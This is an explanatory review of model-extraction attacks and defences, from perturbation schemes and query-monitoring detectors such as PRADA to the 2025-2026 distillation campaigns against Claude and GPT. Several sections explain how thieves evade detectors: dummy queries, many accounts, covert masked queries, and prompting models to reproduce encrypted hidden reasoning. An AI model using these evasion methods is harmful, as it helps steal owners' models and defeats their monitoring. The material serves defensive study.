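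Averaging removes noise unless the noise is correlated across inputs. If each error has standard deviation σ and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of *k* errors has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*), which never falls below ρσ². With σ = 0.10 and ρ = 0.25, the typical error stays above 0.05 however many queries the attacker sends. The extreme case is adding the same constant to every answer, but an attacker who knows one true score can then work out the constant and subtract it from the rest. The owner therefore needs errors that are correlated across inputs but too complicated for the attacker to undo.

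### Poisoning the surrogate's training

Orekondy and colleagues chose the errors to disrupt the surrogate's training. At each small step of training, the attacker compares the surrogate's scores with the victim's and calculates which way to adjust the surrogate's weights. The defence, maximising angular deviation (MAD), returns false scores that turn this adjustment as far as possible from the direction the true scores would give. If θ is the angle between the two directions, MAD maximises 2(1 − cos θ).

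The owner can't see the attacker's surrogate, so MAD calculates the angle on a stand-in network with random weights. For each query, it tries putting all the probability on each class in turn and finds the class that changes the direction of the adjustment most. It then shifts the true scores towards that class until the total change reaches a set limit.

After 50,000 queries, the Knockoff Nets surrogate of a digit classifier had 69.8% accuracy instead of 99.1%, while the service lost less than one percentage point. For a bird classifier, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the service's fell by two points. Sending each image several times didn't help the attacker.

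Much of MAD's strength depends on changing some labels. Against a variant that kept every label correct, an attacker who ignored the scores and trained only on the labels could, at best, recover all of the original accuracy. Against the full version, the same approach still left a CIFAR-10 surrogate's accuracy nine points lower.

Later schemes refine the idea. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) misdirects the surrogate's training more than MAD does. *ADS-C* (2026) keeps the top label correct and reports that agreement between surrogate and victim fell from 83% to 52% on CIFAR-10. It also reports that an attacker who knows the defence can trust every label, and that the defence leaves the scores unaltered on the inputs where the model is least certain, which are the most informative.

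### ModelGuard: planning for an attacker who knows the defence

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) assumes such an attacker from the start. The attacker knows the victim's architecture, can reproduce the defence on their own computer and can send unlimited queries, but sees only the answers. The attacker first estimates the true scores from the altered ones, then trains a surrogate on the estimates.

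The owner replaces the true scores *Y* with altered scores *Ŷ*, from which the attacker forms an estimate *Ỹ* of the true scores. The owner chooses *Ŷ* to maximise the loss *L*(*Ỹ*, *Y*), which measures how far the estimate is from the true scores. The total change to any one list of scores must stay within a budget ε, and the top class must remain the same. The altered scores must also be valid probabilities, so the total change can never exceed 2.

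The owner can't solve this directly without knowing how the attacker makes the estimate. One version of the defence, ModelGuard-W, assumes that the attacker uses the altered scores as they are. The other, ModelGuard-S, assumes that the attacker makes the best possible estimate, which is the average of all the true scores that could have produced the answer. For example, a score rounded to 0.3 could have been anything from 0.25 to 0.35. If all those values are equally likely, the best estimate is 0.3.

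For *N* queries and *C* classes, Tang and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of any estimate satisfies

E‖*Ỹ* − *Y*‖² ≥ (*NC* / 2πe) · exp(2*h*(*Y*|*Ŷ*) / *NC*)

Here *h*(*Y*|*Ŷ*) is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the true scores remain after the attacker sees the altered ones. In the rounding example, with one score spread evenly over a width of 0.1, *h* is ln 0.1. The bound gives a typical error of at least 0.024, and the best estimate has an error of 0.029. Raising the entropy raises the minimum error, so ModelGuard-S is designed to make each answer reveal as little as possible about the true scores.

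This bound holds for every method of estimating the scores, but it limits only how well the attacker can recover them. The labels stay correct, and the formula doesn't predict a surrogate's accuracy.

ModelGuard-S raises the entropy by giving many inputs the same answer. For each class, it keeps an ordered list of past answers. It returns the first one within the budget, or adds the true scores to the end of the list if none is close enough. With a budget of 0.5 and three classes, four queries might go like this:

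| True scores | Scores returned | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | The list is empty |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Total change is 0.20 |
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | Total change would be 0.70 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Total change is 0.40 |

The last input is closer to the second stored answer, but the service returns the first stored answer that fits. If it returned the closest one, its answer to a repeated query could change as the list grew, and the change would show that the true scores lay near the border between two groups. Tang and colleagues tested this by sending 50,000 images twice to a service that returned the closest answer. On Caltech256, a collection of 256 kinds of object, 2,335 answers changed. Averaging the old and new answers cut the attacker's mean error on those images from 0.300 to 0.193.

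They then tried seven ways of using the answers. The simplest attacker trained on the scores as given, another kept only the labels, and a third averaged the answers to distorted copies of each image. The most sophisticated attackers either trained a network to undo the alterations or looked up which true scores could have produced the altered ones. The table shows the highest accuracy any attack reached with a budget of 1.0. None of the table's four defences changed the victim's labels.

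| Victim's task | Victim | No defence | Rounding | MAD | Labels only | ModelGuard-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 85.67% | 83.00% | 81.76% | 82.80% | 75.81% | 75.17% |
| 200 species of bird | 82.19% | 71.28% | 66.33% | 71.16% | 53.33% | 55.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.11% | 65.96% | 64.83% | 65.25% | 61.19% | 59.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.70% | 87.86% | 87.37% | 87.20% | 86.16% | 85.36% |

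Testing a defence against a naive attacker can be misleading. On Caltech256, ModelGuard-W held the simplest attack to 56.02%, the best result of any defence, but the lookup attack reached 80.83% against it.

The lookup attack used a table of scores sampled from around the true ones, which is help a real thief would lack. This makes the test of ModelGuard-S stricter, but it also exaggerates how badly the other defences fail. Even so, an attack without this help, which trained a network to undo the alterations, reached 80.16% against MAD on Caltech256. Tang and colleagues couldn't run the perfect version of the lookup attack because it would need a table of every possible set of scores.

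ModelGuard-S protects a model about as well as returning only labels, but honest customers still get some useful information from the scores. It could hardly protect the model much better while keeping every label correct, since an attacker can always ignore the scores.

### Differential privacy at the decision boundary

Other researchers have altered the labels themselves. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) protects a two-class model's decision boundary, where the label changes, because many label-only attacks concentrate their queries there. The owner chooses a distance Δ, and all inputs closer than Δ to the boundary form a sensitive zone. To test whether an input is in the zone, the service moves it by Δ in both directions along each feature and checks whether the label changes. It returns true labels outside the zone and flips some of those inside.

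Their guarantee adapts differential privacy, a way of limiting how much a randomised answer can reveal. Take two inputs in the zone. Given the two labels returned, the probability that the true labels match, divided by the probability that they differ, must lie between e^−ε and e^ε. (This ε measures privacy and has nothing to do with ModelGuard's budget.) At ε = 0.01, the ratio lies between 0.990 and 1.010, so the two answers reveal almost nothing about whether the boundary runs between the inputs. The service achieves this by keeping the true label with probability

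½ + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

At ε = 0.01 this is 53.5%, so the service flips the label 46.5% of the time.

The service also stores each altered answer and returns it whenever it receives the same query. Otherwise an attacker could send an input 1,000 times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 99% of the time. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) describes an attack that defeats the scheme when the service doesn't store answers.

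The inequality covers only two answers at a time, although Zheng and colleagues say the guarantee holds for any number of queries. Because the service makes a fresh random choice for each new input, an attacker can query 1,000 slightly different points on the same side of the boundary and take the majority answer. Storing answers doesn't prevent this, because no query repeats. The proof also depends on the two true labels being equally likely to match or differ before the attacker sees any answers, but close neighbours nearly always match. The guarantee set by ε does not apply outside the zone, where the true labels already confine the boundary to a band about 2Δ wide.

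In experiments on mushroom and income data with ε = 0.01, the defence lowered the copy's agreement with the original inside the zone by up to 12%. Reducing ε from 0.64 to 0.01 accounted for at most 4%, and the width of the zone had a larger effect. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) notes that agreement in the same experiments could still approach 90% after many queries.

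Researchers are still developing boundary defences. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) proposes one that alters near-boundary answers from models that make decisions, such as which short video to recommend. The paper proves a limit on how much users lose and a minimum expected error for attackers who fit a surrogate to the answers. The second result doesn't cover attackers who use the answers in other ways.

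### Measuring the cost of theft

An owner also needs to know whether a defence makes stealing a model more expensive than building one honestly. Wang and colleagues define four quantities for this. *Utility loss* is the average error that a defence adds to users' answers. The *necessary stealing sample size* is the smallest number of queries that brings a surrogate's expected error down to a chosen level. *Attack strength* is the cost of reaching that level with independently collected data, divided by the cost with the victim's answers. *Defence strength* is the cost of reaching that level with the defended answers, divided by the cost with independently collected data.

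Suppose an honest competitor needs 10,000 examples at 10 cents each, or $1,000, and a thief needs 2,000 queries at one cent each, or $20. The attack strength is the honest cost divided by the theft cost, which is 50. If a defence raises the number of queries to 200,000, stealing costs $2,000, and the defence strength, which is the inverse ratio, is 2. The formal definitions take the limit of these ratios as the permitted error shrinks to zero. For an undefended linear model, the attack strength is infinite, because a few queries recover the model exactly, while noisy real-world data never quite does.

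Suppose the thief fits a polynomial to *n* answers, and the defence gives honest users an average squared error of *U*. Under the framework, if the defence adds independent noise to each answer, the thief's error shrinks roughly as *U*/*n*, so the thief's model soon becomes more accurate than the answers honest users receive. If the defence adds the same constant to every answer, the thief's error stays at about *U*.

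Wang and colleagues' method, Order Disguise, can make the thief's error larger than *U*. It shapes the false answers to resemble a more complicated curve, so the thief chooses a polynomial with too many terms and predicts badly. In a simulation with a quadratic function, Order Disguise was the only defence tested that hurt the thief more than the users.

They also studied a thief who may use any learning method on one batch of random queries to a reasonably smooth function. The effect of independent noise again fades quickly as the number of queries grows. If the correlation between errors falls slowly, as 1/*k*^γ for answers *k* places apart, the thief's error after *n* queries shrinks no faster than 1/*n*^γ. With γ = 0.5, the thief needs at least four times as many queries to halve the error.

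One practical test used a hate speech detector trained on about 160,000 labelled comments. At one cent per label, the data would cost over $1,000. Without a defence, $10 of queries produced a surrogate with 90% of the detector's performance. Randomly shuffling some of the detector's scores barely slowed the theft. Misleading Shift worked much better. It raises the score of whichever class is most common among the queries, so the surrogate learns to put nearly every comment in that class.

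Wang and colleagues conclude that alterations should be designed for the attacker's learning method, but this is also a weakness because the attacker can change methods. Misleading Shift adds the same amount to the logarithm of one class's score each time, so an attacker who knows the defence and has some correctly labelled comments could probably estimate the amount and remove it. The experiment didn't test this.

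### Defending without spotting the thief

Owners rarely know which customers are trying to steal their model. A defence called Adaptive Misinformation therefore gives wrong answers only to inputs unlike the model's training data, on the assumption that honest customers rarely send such inputs. In Tang and colleagues' tests on Caltech256, the best attack still reached 82.78%, compared with 83.00% without a defence.

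*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that a thief's queries look unusual. It sets up two nested training problems. In the inner one, a simulated thief trains the best clone it can from the model's answers. In the outer one, the owner adjusts the model to make such clones as poor as possible while keeping its answers accurate on ordinary inputs. The finished defence uses an ensemble, a group of distilled models that answer together. How well it protects a real service depends on how closely real thieves' training methods match the simulated thief's.

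### What honest users lose

Defences that alter labels do the most harm to customers with borderline cases. If Zheng and colleagues' mushroom classifier were a real service, anyone asking about a mushroom near the boundary between edible and poisonous would get an answer little better than a coin flip. Because the service stores its answers, asking again would return the same mistake. With ε = 0.01 and the widest zone, more than 80% of answers were still the model's own in three of the four experiments, and the proportion was lower in the fourth.

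ModelGuard keeps the labels correct but makes the scores less accurate. With a budget of 1.0, it can change the top score by up to 0.5, so a diagnosis with 95% confidence could come back with 45%. Customers also use scores to recognise images unlike anything the model was trained on. Tang and colleagues measured how often a detector based on the scores would rank a familiar image above an unfamiliar one. With ModelGuard-S, the rate stayed at 80% or more for budgets up to 0.75, and in most cases at 70% or more for budgets up to 1.5. With labels alone, it was 50%, no better than chance.

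The same trade-off appears in recent work on language models. *Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026) studies whether a service's answers reveal the origin of an adapter, a small set of added weights that customises a model. Rounding the scores or returning only the highest few hid almost nothing. Returning only labels stopped the leak the researchers measured, but lowered usefulness by 0.167 on their scale. *DistillGuard* (2026) found that rewording correct text answers without changing their meaning left them almost as good for training a copy. It concludes that an effective defence must either make answers less correct or less informative, or work outside the answers, for example by looking for suspicious queries.

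## Watching the queries: PRADA and the limits of detection

A service that leaves its answers intact can still try to detect which clients are copying its model. It can then close their accounts, as AI companies have done with suspected copiers of language models, or send them false answers. But thieves and honest customers both send inputs and read the answers, so the service has to tell them apart by the inputs they choose.

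*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) tries to detect thieves who have few real images and generate the rest. One such attack, by Papernot and others, starts with a small set of real images, such as 100 handwritten digits, and trains a rough surrogate on the victim model's labels for them. It then makes a new image from each old one by moving every pixel a fixed step lighter or darker, whichever lowers the surrogate's confidence in the label. The thief sends the new images to the victim model for labels, retrains the surrogate and repeats, doubling the collection each time.

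The fixed step makes the theft detectable. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If each one changes by 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the new image lies √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8 from the old one. Apart from the effect of pixels that are already fully black or white, this distance is the same for every new image. The distances between an honest customer's images vary, and Juuti and colleagues found that they roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

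### How PRADA raises an alarm

PRADA keeps a separate record for each client and updates it with every query:

1. *Measure the distance.* The model classifies the new image. PRADA then finds the closest image it has stored from the same client in the same class, and adds the distance between the two to a list.

2. *Decide whether to store the image.* PRADA stores the image only if the distance is above a threshold, roughly the average for the stored images of that class minus one standard deviation. This saves memory, and a client's record takes up between 1 and 30 megabytes.

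3. *Test the list.* Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any that are more than three standard deviations from the average. It then sorts the rest and calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, *W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)². Here *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th smallest distance, *x̄* is the average, and the constants *a*ᵢ reflect the spacing expected in a normal sample. *W* is close to 1 for a normal distribution and lower for anything else.

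4. *Raise the alarm* if *W* falls below a threshold δ, which the owner sets.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on an MNIST classifier and a classifier of German road signs. To count false alarms, they simulated honest clients who each sent 6,000 images. They divided these queries into blocks of 50 and recorded the share of blocks with an alarm. The last three columns of the table show how many queries each attack made before PRADA caught it.

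| Victim | δ | False alarms | Random images, then a search for the boundary | Small fixed steps | Large steps in varied directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 |
| Road signs | 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed |
| Road signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed |
| Road signs | 0.94 | 0.1%* | 5,020 | 430 | 440 |

*Excludes the simulated cars described below.

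PRADA detected most attacks soon after they switched from real or random images to constructed ones. The first attack went undetected for longer only because it began with 5,000 random images, and querying a neural network with random images reveals little about it.

Juuti and colleagues designed the attack that PRADA missed. Its large steps happened to produce distances between queries like those between real images of road signs. Raising δ to 0.94 caught the attack but also set off many false alarms for a client that behaved like a self-driving car. A car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, so its images come in tight clusters with large gaps between them. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable enough for every use.

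Other detectors that compare a client's queries face the same trade-off. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda and colleagues prove upper limits on how often a broad class of these detectors can detect an attack, and relate these limits to the false alarm rate. They study attacks that search for an input the model gets wrong, which also involve many similar queries.

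### Ways around a detector

A thief who knows how PRADA works can pad the attack with dummy queries that make the distances between queries look normal. Juuti and colleagues calculated that this would take three to ten dummies for each query in the attack itself. One attack on the digit classifier needed 14,274 dummies to hide 1,600 useful queries, and those dummies would have cost $1.43 at Amazon's 2016 price.

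The calculation assumes that the thief can make images at exactly the right distances. Juuti and colleagues tried four ways of making such images and none worked, but that is weak evidence that a more determined thief would fail.

A thief can evade PRADA more easily by opening more accounts. PRADA doesn't test a client's first 100 queries, so a thief who sends only 100 from each account never triggers it. The best attack on the digit classifier used 102,400 queries to reach 97.9% agreement with the victim, so it would need 1,024 accounts to avoid detection this way. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that enough accounts will always defeat PRADA.

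A thief can also send real photographs, as in the Knockoff Nets attack. These aren't altered copies of each other, so they lack the telltale step that PRADA looks for. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* proposes detecting this attack with a classifier that checks whether each picture belongs to the victim's task. The classifier is trained on the victim's training images and 90,000 miscellaneous ImageNet photographs. It judges every query separately, so extra accounts don't help the thief. The table shows how well it separated the victim's test images, which stood in for honest queries, from 10,000 other ImageNet photographs.

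| Victim's task | Thief's queries flagged | Honest queries passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 99% | 99% |
| 43 kinds of road sign | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% |
| 200 species of bird | 93% | 93% |
| 256 kinds of object | 63% | 56% |

The detector works well for specialised tasks and badly for general ones, where a thief's miscellaneous pictures look like a customer's. Even 93% accuracy is of limited use when theft is rare. If one in 1,000 queries to the bird classifier comes from a thief, 100,000 queries include 100 from the thief. The detector flags 93 of those and about 7,000 honest ones, so nearly 99% of its alarms are false. The owner could instead look for accounts with an unusually high share of flagged queries, but a thief could again hide by using many accounts.

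The detector also assumes that the thief doesn't have suitable pictures. Someone who knows that the service identifies birds can download photographs of birds. The detector would then do no better than chance, and the thief would get a better surrogate. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* argues that every method that looks for out-of-place inputs has this limitation.

Limiting how fast clients can send queries only slows the theft. Charging upfront for more than 100,000 queries would make opening many accounts expensive, but would also exclude small customers. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* concludes that services selling large numbers of cheap predictions can't stop a well-prepared thief.

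### Harder puzzles for more revealing queries

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that makes each client solve a puzzle before receiving an answer. The puzzle takes more computing time if the client's queries reveal more. The service doesn't have to decide who is a thief, and its answers stay correct.

The puzzle is HashCash, which is also the basis of Bitcoin mining. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into random-looking bits. The service sends a string of text, and the client looks for an ending to add so that the hash of the combined text starts with *k* zeros. The client can only guess, and needs 2ᵏ guesses on average, so 10 zeros take about 1,000 guesses and 20 take about a million. The service can check the solution by running the hash function once.

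To measure what a query reveals, the owner trains a group of models, called teachers, on their own data and has them vote on the label. There were 250 teachers for MNIST. If nearly all of them agree, the answer reveals little about the training data, while a close vote reveals more. Dziedzic and colleagues imagine adding random noise with standard deviation σ to each count and ask how likely this is to change the winner. The probability is at most

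½ Σ erfc((*n*\* − *n*ᵢ) / 2σ)

where *n*\* is the number of votes for the winner, *n*ᵢ is the number for another class, and erfc is a standard function that falls quickly from 1 towards zero. With σ = 10, a vote of 240 to 10 gives practically zero, and a vote of 130 to 120 gives 24%. A higher probability means a higher privacy cost. The service adds up each client's costs and compares the total with what an ordinary customer would have run up after the same number of queries. The time needed for the next puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

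The table shows the total time taken by an ordinary customer and by several thieves. The last column gives the accuracy of a surrogate trained on the answers.

| Task | Client | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary customer | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| MNIST | Knockoff Nets | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
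| MNIST | MixMatch | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 23.9 hours | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

The puzzles made Knockoff Nets 174 times slower on CIFAR-10 and 289 times slower on MNIST, while ordinary customers waited at most 23% longer. But a model that was expensive to build is still worth a day of computing to a thief, who can also spread the puzzles over several machines.

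The defence barely affected MixMatch, the most accurate attack on both tasks, because MixMatch uses pictures of the right kind, and so the thief's queries required no more work than a customer's. Dziedzic and colleagues also tested thieves who knew about the defence and chose the pictures from the right dataset that required the least work. These thieves did as much work as ordinary customers, because the amount required varied little from picture to picture.

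The experiment treated honest clients as users who sent random images from the same dataset as the victim's training data, and the results for honest clients depend on that definition. A real customer with unusual photographs might have to solve puzzles as hard as those given to a Knockoff Nets thief.

Opening new accounts would also reset a thief's total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest pricing each query separately to prevent this, but leave the idea for future work.

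### When detection could be provably secure

Each of these detectors failed against some attack, which leaves open whether a better one could succeed. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) studies this question for all defences that judge clients by the distribution of their queries. He calls these defences observational. Such a defence is *complete* if honest clients can use the model freely, and *sound* if it catches and stops clients who try to copy the model.

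One route to a proof starts from the difference between choosing queries and receiving random examples. MIT's *Lecture 19* (2026) gives a simple case, in which a straight line through a known point separates two classes. A thief who chooses queries can find the line's angle to within an error of ε in about log(1/ε) queries, by repeatedly halving the range of possible angles. Learning the angle from random examples takes about 1/ε of them. For an error of 0.001, that is around 12 chosen queries or 1,000 random examples.

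Suppose that honest clients send random inputs, and that a defence serves only clients whose queries look random. A thief who gets past it obtains nothing more useful than labelled random inputs. If no efficient algorithm can learn the model from such examples, the thief can't copy it, and the defence is both complete and sound. But the proof requires a model that is practically impossible to learn from random examples, and the line in the MIT lecture can be learned from only 1,000 of them.

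Commercial classifiers seem unlikely to meet this condition. If a company trained its classifier on ordinary labelled images, such images are enough to learn the task. A thief with similar images can get the labels from the service, though the thief may need many images.

The condition is more plausible for some decision trees. Researchers know how to learn trees efficiently by choosing queries, but believe learning them from random examples alone is hard. A defence that forced clients to send random-looking queries might therefore protect a tree.

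Karchmer proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient observational defence for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can express can be sound if it meets a basic form of completeness. Polynomial size means that the size of the tree grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) still cites this as the impossibility result for such defences.

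### How covert learning hides a query

The proof uses a method that Canetti and Karchmer (2021) devised in *Covert Learning* for a different problem. They imagine a biologist who wants to learn from experiments that everyone in the lab can see, without letting anyone else learn from them. They point out that the same method would let a thief evade detection by a service that monitors queries.

Suppose a model takes four yes-or-no features, written as four bits. It returns 1 if exactly one of features 2 and 3 is present, and 0 otherwise. A thief could find out which features matter by sending 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, but a monitor might notice the pattern. The thief can disguise the second query, 0100, as follows.

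1. *Send random inputs.* The thief sends 1011, 0110 and 1101 and receives 1, 0 and 1.

2. *Make a mask.* The thief secretly picks the first and third inputs and adds them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The result is 0110. The thief then flips a few bits at random, in this case the last one, to get 0111.

3. *Send the masked query.* Adding the mask to 0100 gives 0011. The thief sends this and receives 1.

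4. *Remove the mask.* This model's answers add up in the same way as its inputs. The two inputs in the mask had answers of 1 and 1, which add up to 0, so the answer to 0100 must be 1. Feature 2 matters.

The random flip did not affect the result because the model does not use feature 4. A flip in feature 2 or 3 would have given the wrong result, but flips are rare and the thief can repeat the process with new masks.

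The monitor sees four strings that all look random. To spot the masked one, it would have to work out which earlier inputs went into the mask. With three inputs there are only eight possible selections, but with 1,000 there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Without the flips, the monitor could still find the selection quickly by solving linear equations, but the flips turn the task into a problem called learning parity with noise, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Karchmer's theorem makes the stronger assumption that even some algorithms that take much longer than polynomial time can't solve it.

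A decision tree's answers don't add up as neatly, so the thief can't decode them one at a time. Canetti and Karchmer's algorithm instead combines many masked answers to find small groups of features whose sums, calculated in the same way, tend to match the tree's output. A weighted vote of these groups serves as the surrogate.

They prove that a program with access only to random labelled examples could produce a record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the thief's. This holds even if the observer has other information about the model, as a company would about its own. A defence that turned the thief away would therefore also have to turn away a client who sent random inputs, so it would no longer be complete. The thief can plan the queries in advance and doesn't need to know how the defence works. By the same reasoning, a service that used the queries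 to decide how hard its puzzles should be would give both clients puzzles of about the same difficulty.

### What the theorem leaves open

The masked queries look like random strings of bits, while customers of an image classifier send photographs, so a monitor could reject the masked queries without turning away any real customers. Karchmer extends covert learning to other distributions, but only those in which each feature varies independently, and only for models that depend on a few of the features. Photographs don't meet the first condition, because their neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

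The theorem rules out an efficient observational defence that is complete and sound for all neural networks, since a network can reproduce any small decision tree. Such a defence could still exist for a narrower family of models that excludes these trees. The theorem also guarantees only that the thief makes a polynomial number of queries, which could still be more than a service would answer. It doesn't apply to defences that work without judging queries, such as verifying customers' identities or altering everyone's answers.

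In its original setting, covert learning is useful only where learning from random examples is hard. A thief who can easily learn from random examples can simply send the same kind of inputs as everyone else. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) restates this limit before extending the idea to quantum data.

In *Locally Covert Learning*, Holmgren and Jawale (2023) study a learner who spreads queries over several servers. They limit what the servers can learn even if all but one of them share their records. A thief with several accounts is in a similar position if the company monitors each account separately. A company that pooled the records of all its accounts would remove that protection.

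*QUEEN* (2024) instead limits how many sensitive queries the service answers honestly. It offers a certificate that a surrogate trained on that many honest answers can't get below a certain error. The certificate applies only to a given learning algorithm, so a thief whose algorithm learns more from each answer could get a lower error.

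## Distillation campaigns against Claude and GPT, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that rivalled those of the leading American companies. DeepSeek was soon accused of training R1 on the output of those companies' models. By September 2026, the US government was accusing six Chinese companies of doing the same. The alleged method is the same as in Knockoff Nets, except that the surrogate learns from text.

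### What a surrogate learns from text

Each token in a language model's answer is a small classification, since the model picked it from tens of thousands of others. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gives a copier 1,000 labelled examples, while a classifier's answer gives only one. The copier trains the surrogate to predict each token from everything before it, by minimising

*L* = −Σ ln *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

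Here *x* is the query, *y*ₜ is the victim's token at position *t*, and *q* is the probability the surrogate assigns to that token. A token assigned a probability of 25% adds 1.39 to the loss, and one assigned 50% adds 0.69.

Someone who copies a classifier usually wants a surrogate that can perform the victim's whole task. A company that distils a language model already has a model that reads and writes well, and wants to add particular skills, such as writing software. It therefore cares little about fidelity, meaning how closely its model's outputs match the victim's, or about recovering the victim's exact weights.

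The most valuable text for distillation is the reasoning that current models write before they answer. Suppose a customer asks how many zeros are at the end of 100!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The answer, 24, teaches a surrogate one fact. The reasoning might be that each zero needs a factor of 5, since factors of 2 are plentiful, that 20 of the numbers are multiples of 5, and that four of those are multiples of 25, which supply a second factor each. A surrogate that learns this method can also work out that 200! ends in 49 zeros.

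Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its main competitors therefore hide their models' full reasoning traces and show customers summaries instead. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by the journalist 许, reports Anthropic's own measurement of the difference this makes. A surrogate trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. Hiding the full traces lowered the score by 8.6 points, but the summaries may still have helped considerably, depending on how the surrogate scored before this training.

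### The accusations of 2026

The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes two complaints from February 2026. Google counted over 100,000 requests in one campaign against its Gemini model, and OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models.

Anthropic gave more detail on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers.

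| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which is not many for a business customer. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' queries with those of unrelated customers. PRADA analyses each client separately, so it would struggle to detect this. Anthropic instead looked for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and near-identical prompts repeated tens of thousands of times.

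According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts often asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades as rewards when training a model. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had switched nearly half its traffic to the new model.

The US government took up the accusation in April. In a White House memo reported by the security association ASIS International, the presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios described campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and say these companies have taken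 billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data.

In another report, published on 10 September, Anthropic accused Zhipu, which the agencies call Z.AI, of distilling the cybersecurity skills of leading American models (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026).

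On 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity it found was from the first week of July. In August, Panfilov and colleagues had shown that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from commercial models, even though the companies returned it only in protected form.

OpenAI says that the operators of the July campaign manipulated its models into reproducing the encrypted reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. The encryption prevented anyone without the key from reading the text directly. But a model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so a customer can try to prompt the model to reproduce it.

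### Evidence and replies

Anthropic explains how it identified the three laboratories but doesn't publish the underlying records. It says that details of the requests led it to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's product plans. Outsiders can't check this evidence themselves, although Anthropic says that other companies saw some of the same activity.

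OpenAI linked the central part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

The NSA, CISA and FBI list the models and skills that DeepSeek and Moonshot each allegedly copied, but give no logs, accounts or sample queries. The DeepSeek list covers late 2024 to mid-2025, yet it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, even though OpenAI published its weights for anyone to download. These entries don't refute the main accusation, but they make the lists hard to rely on.

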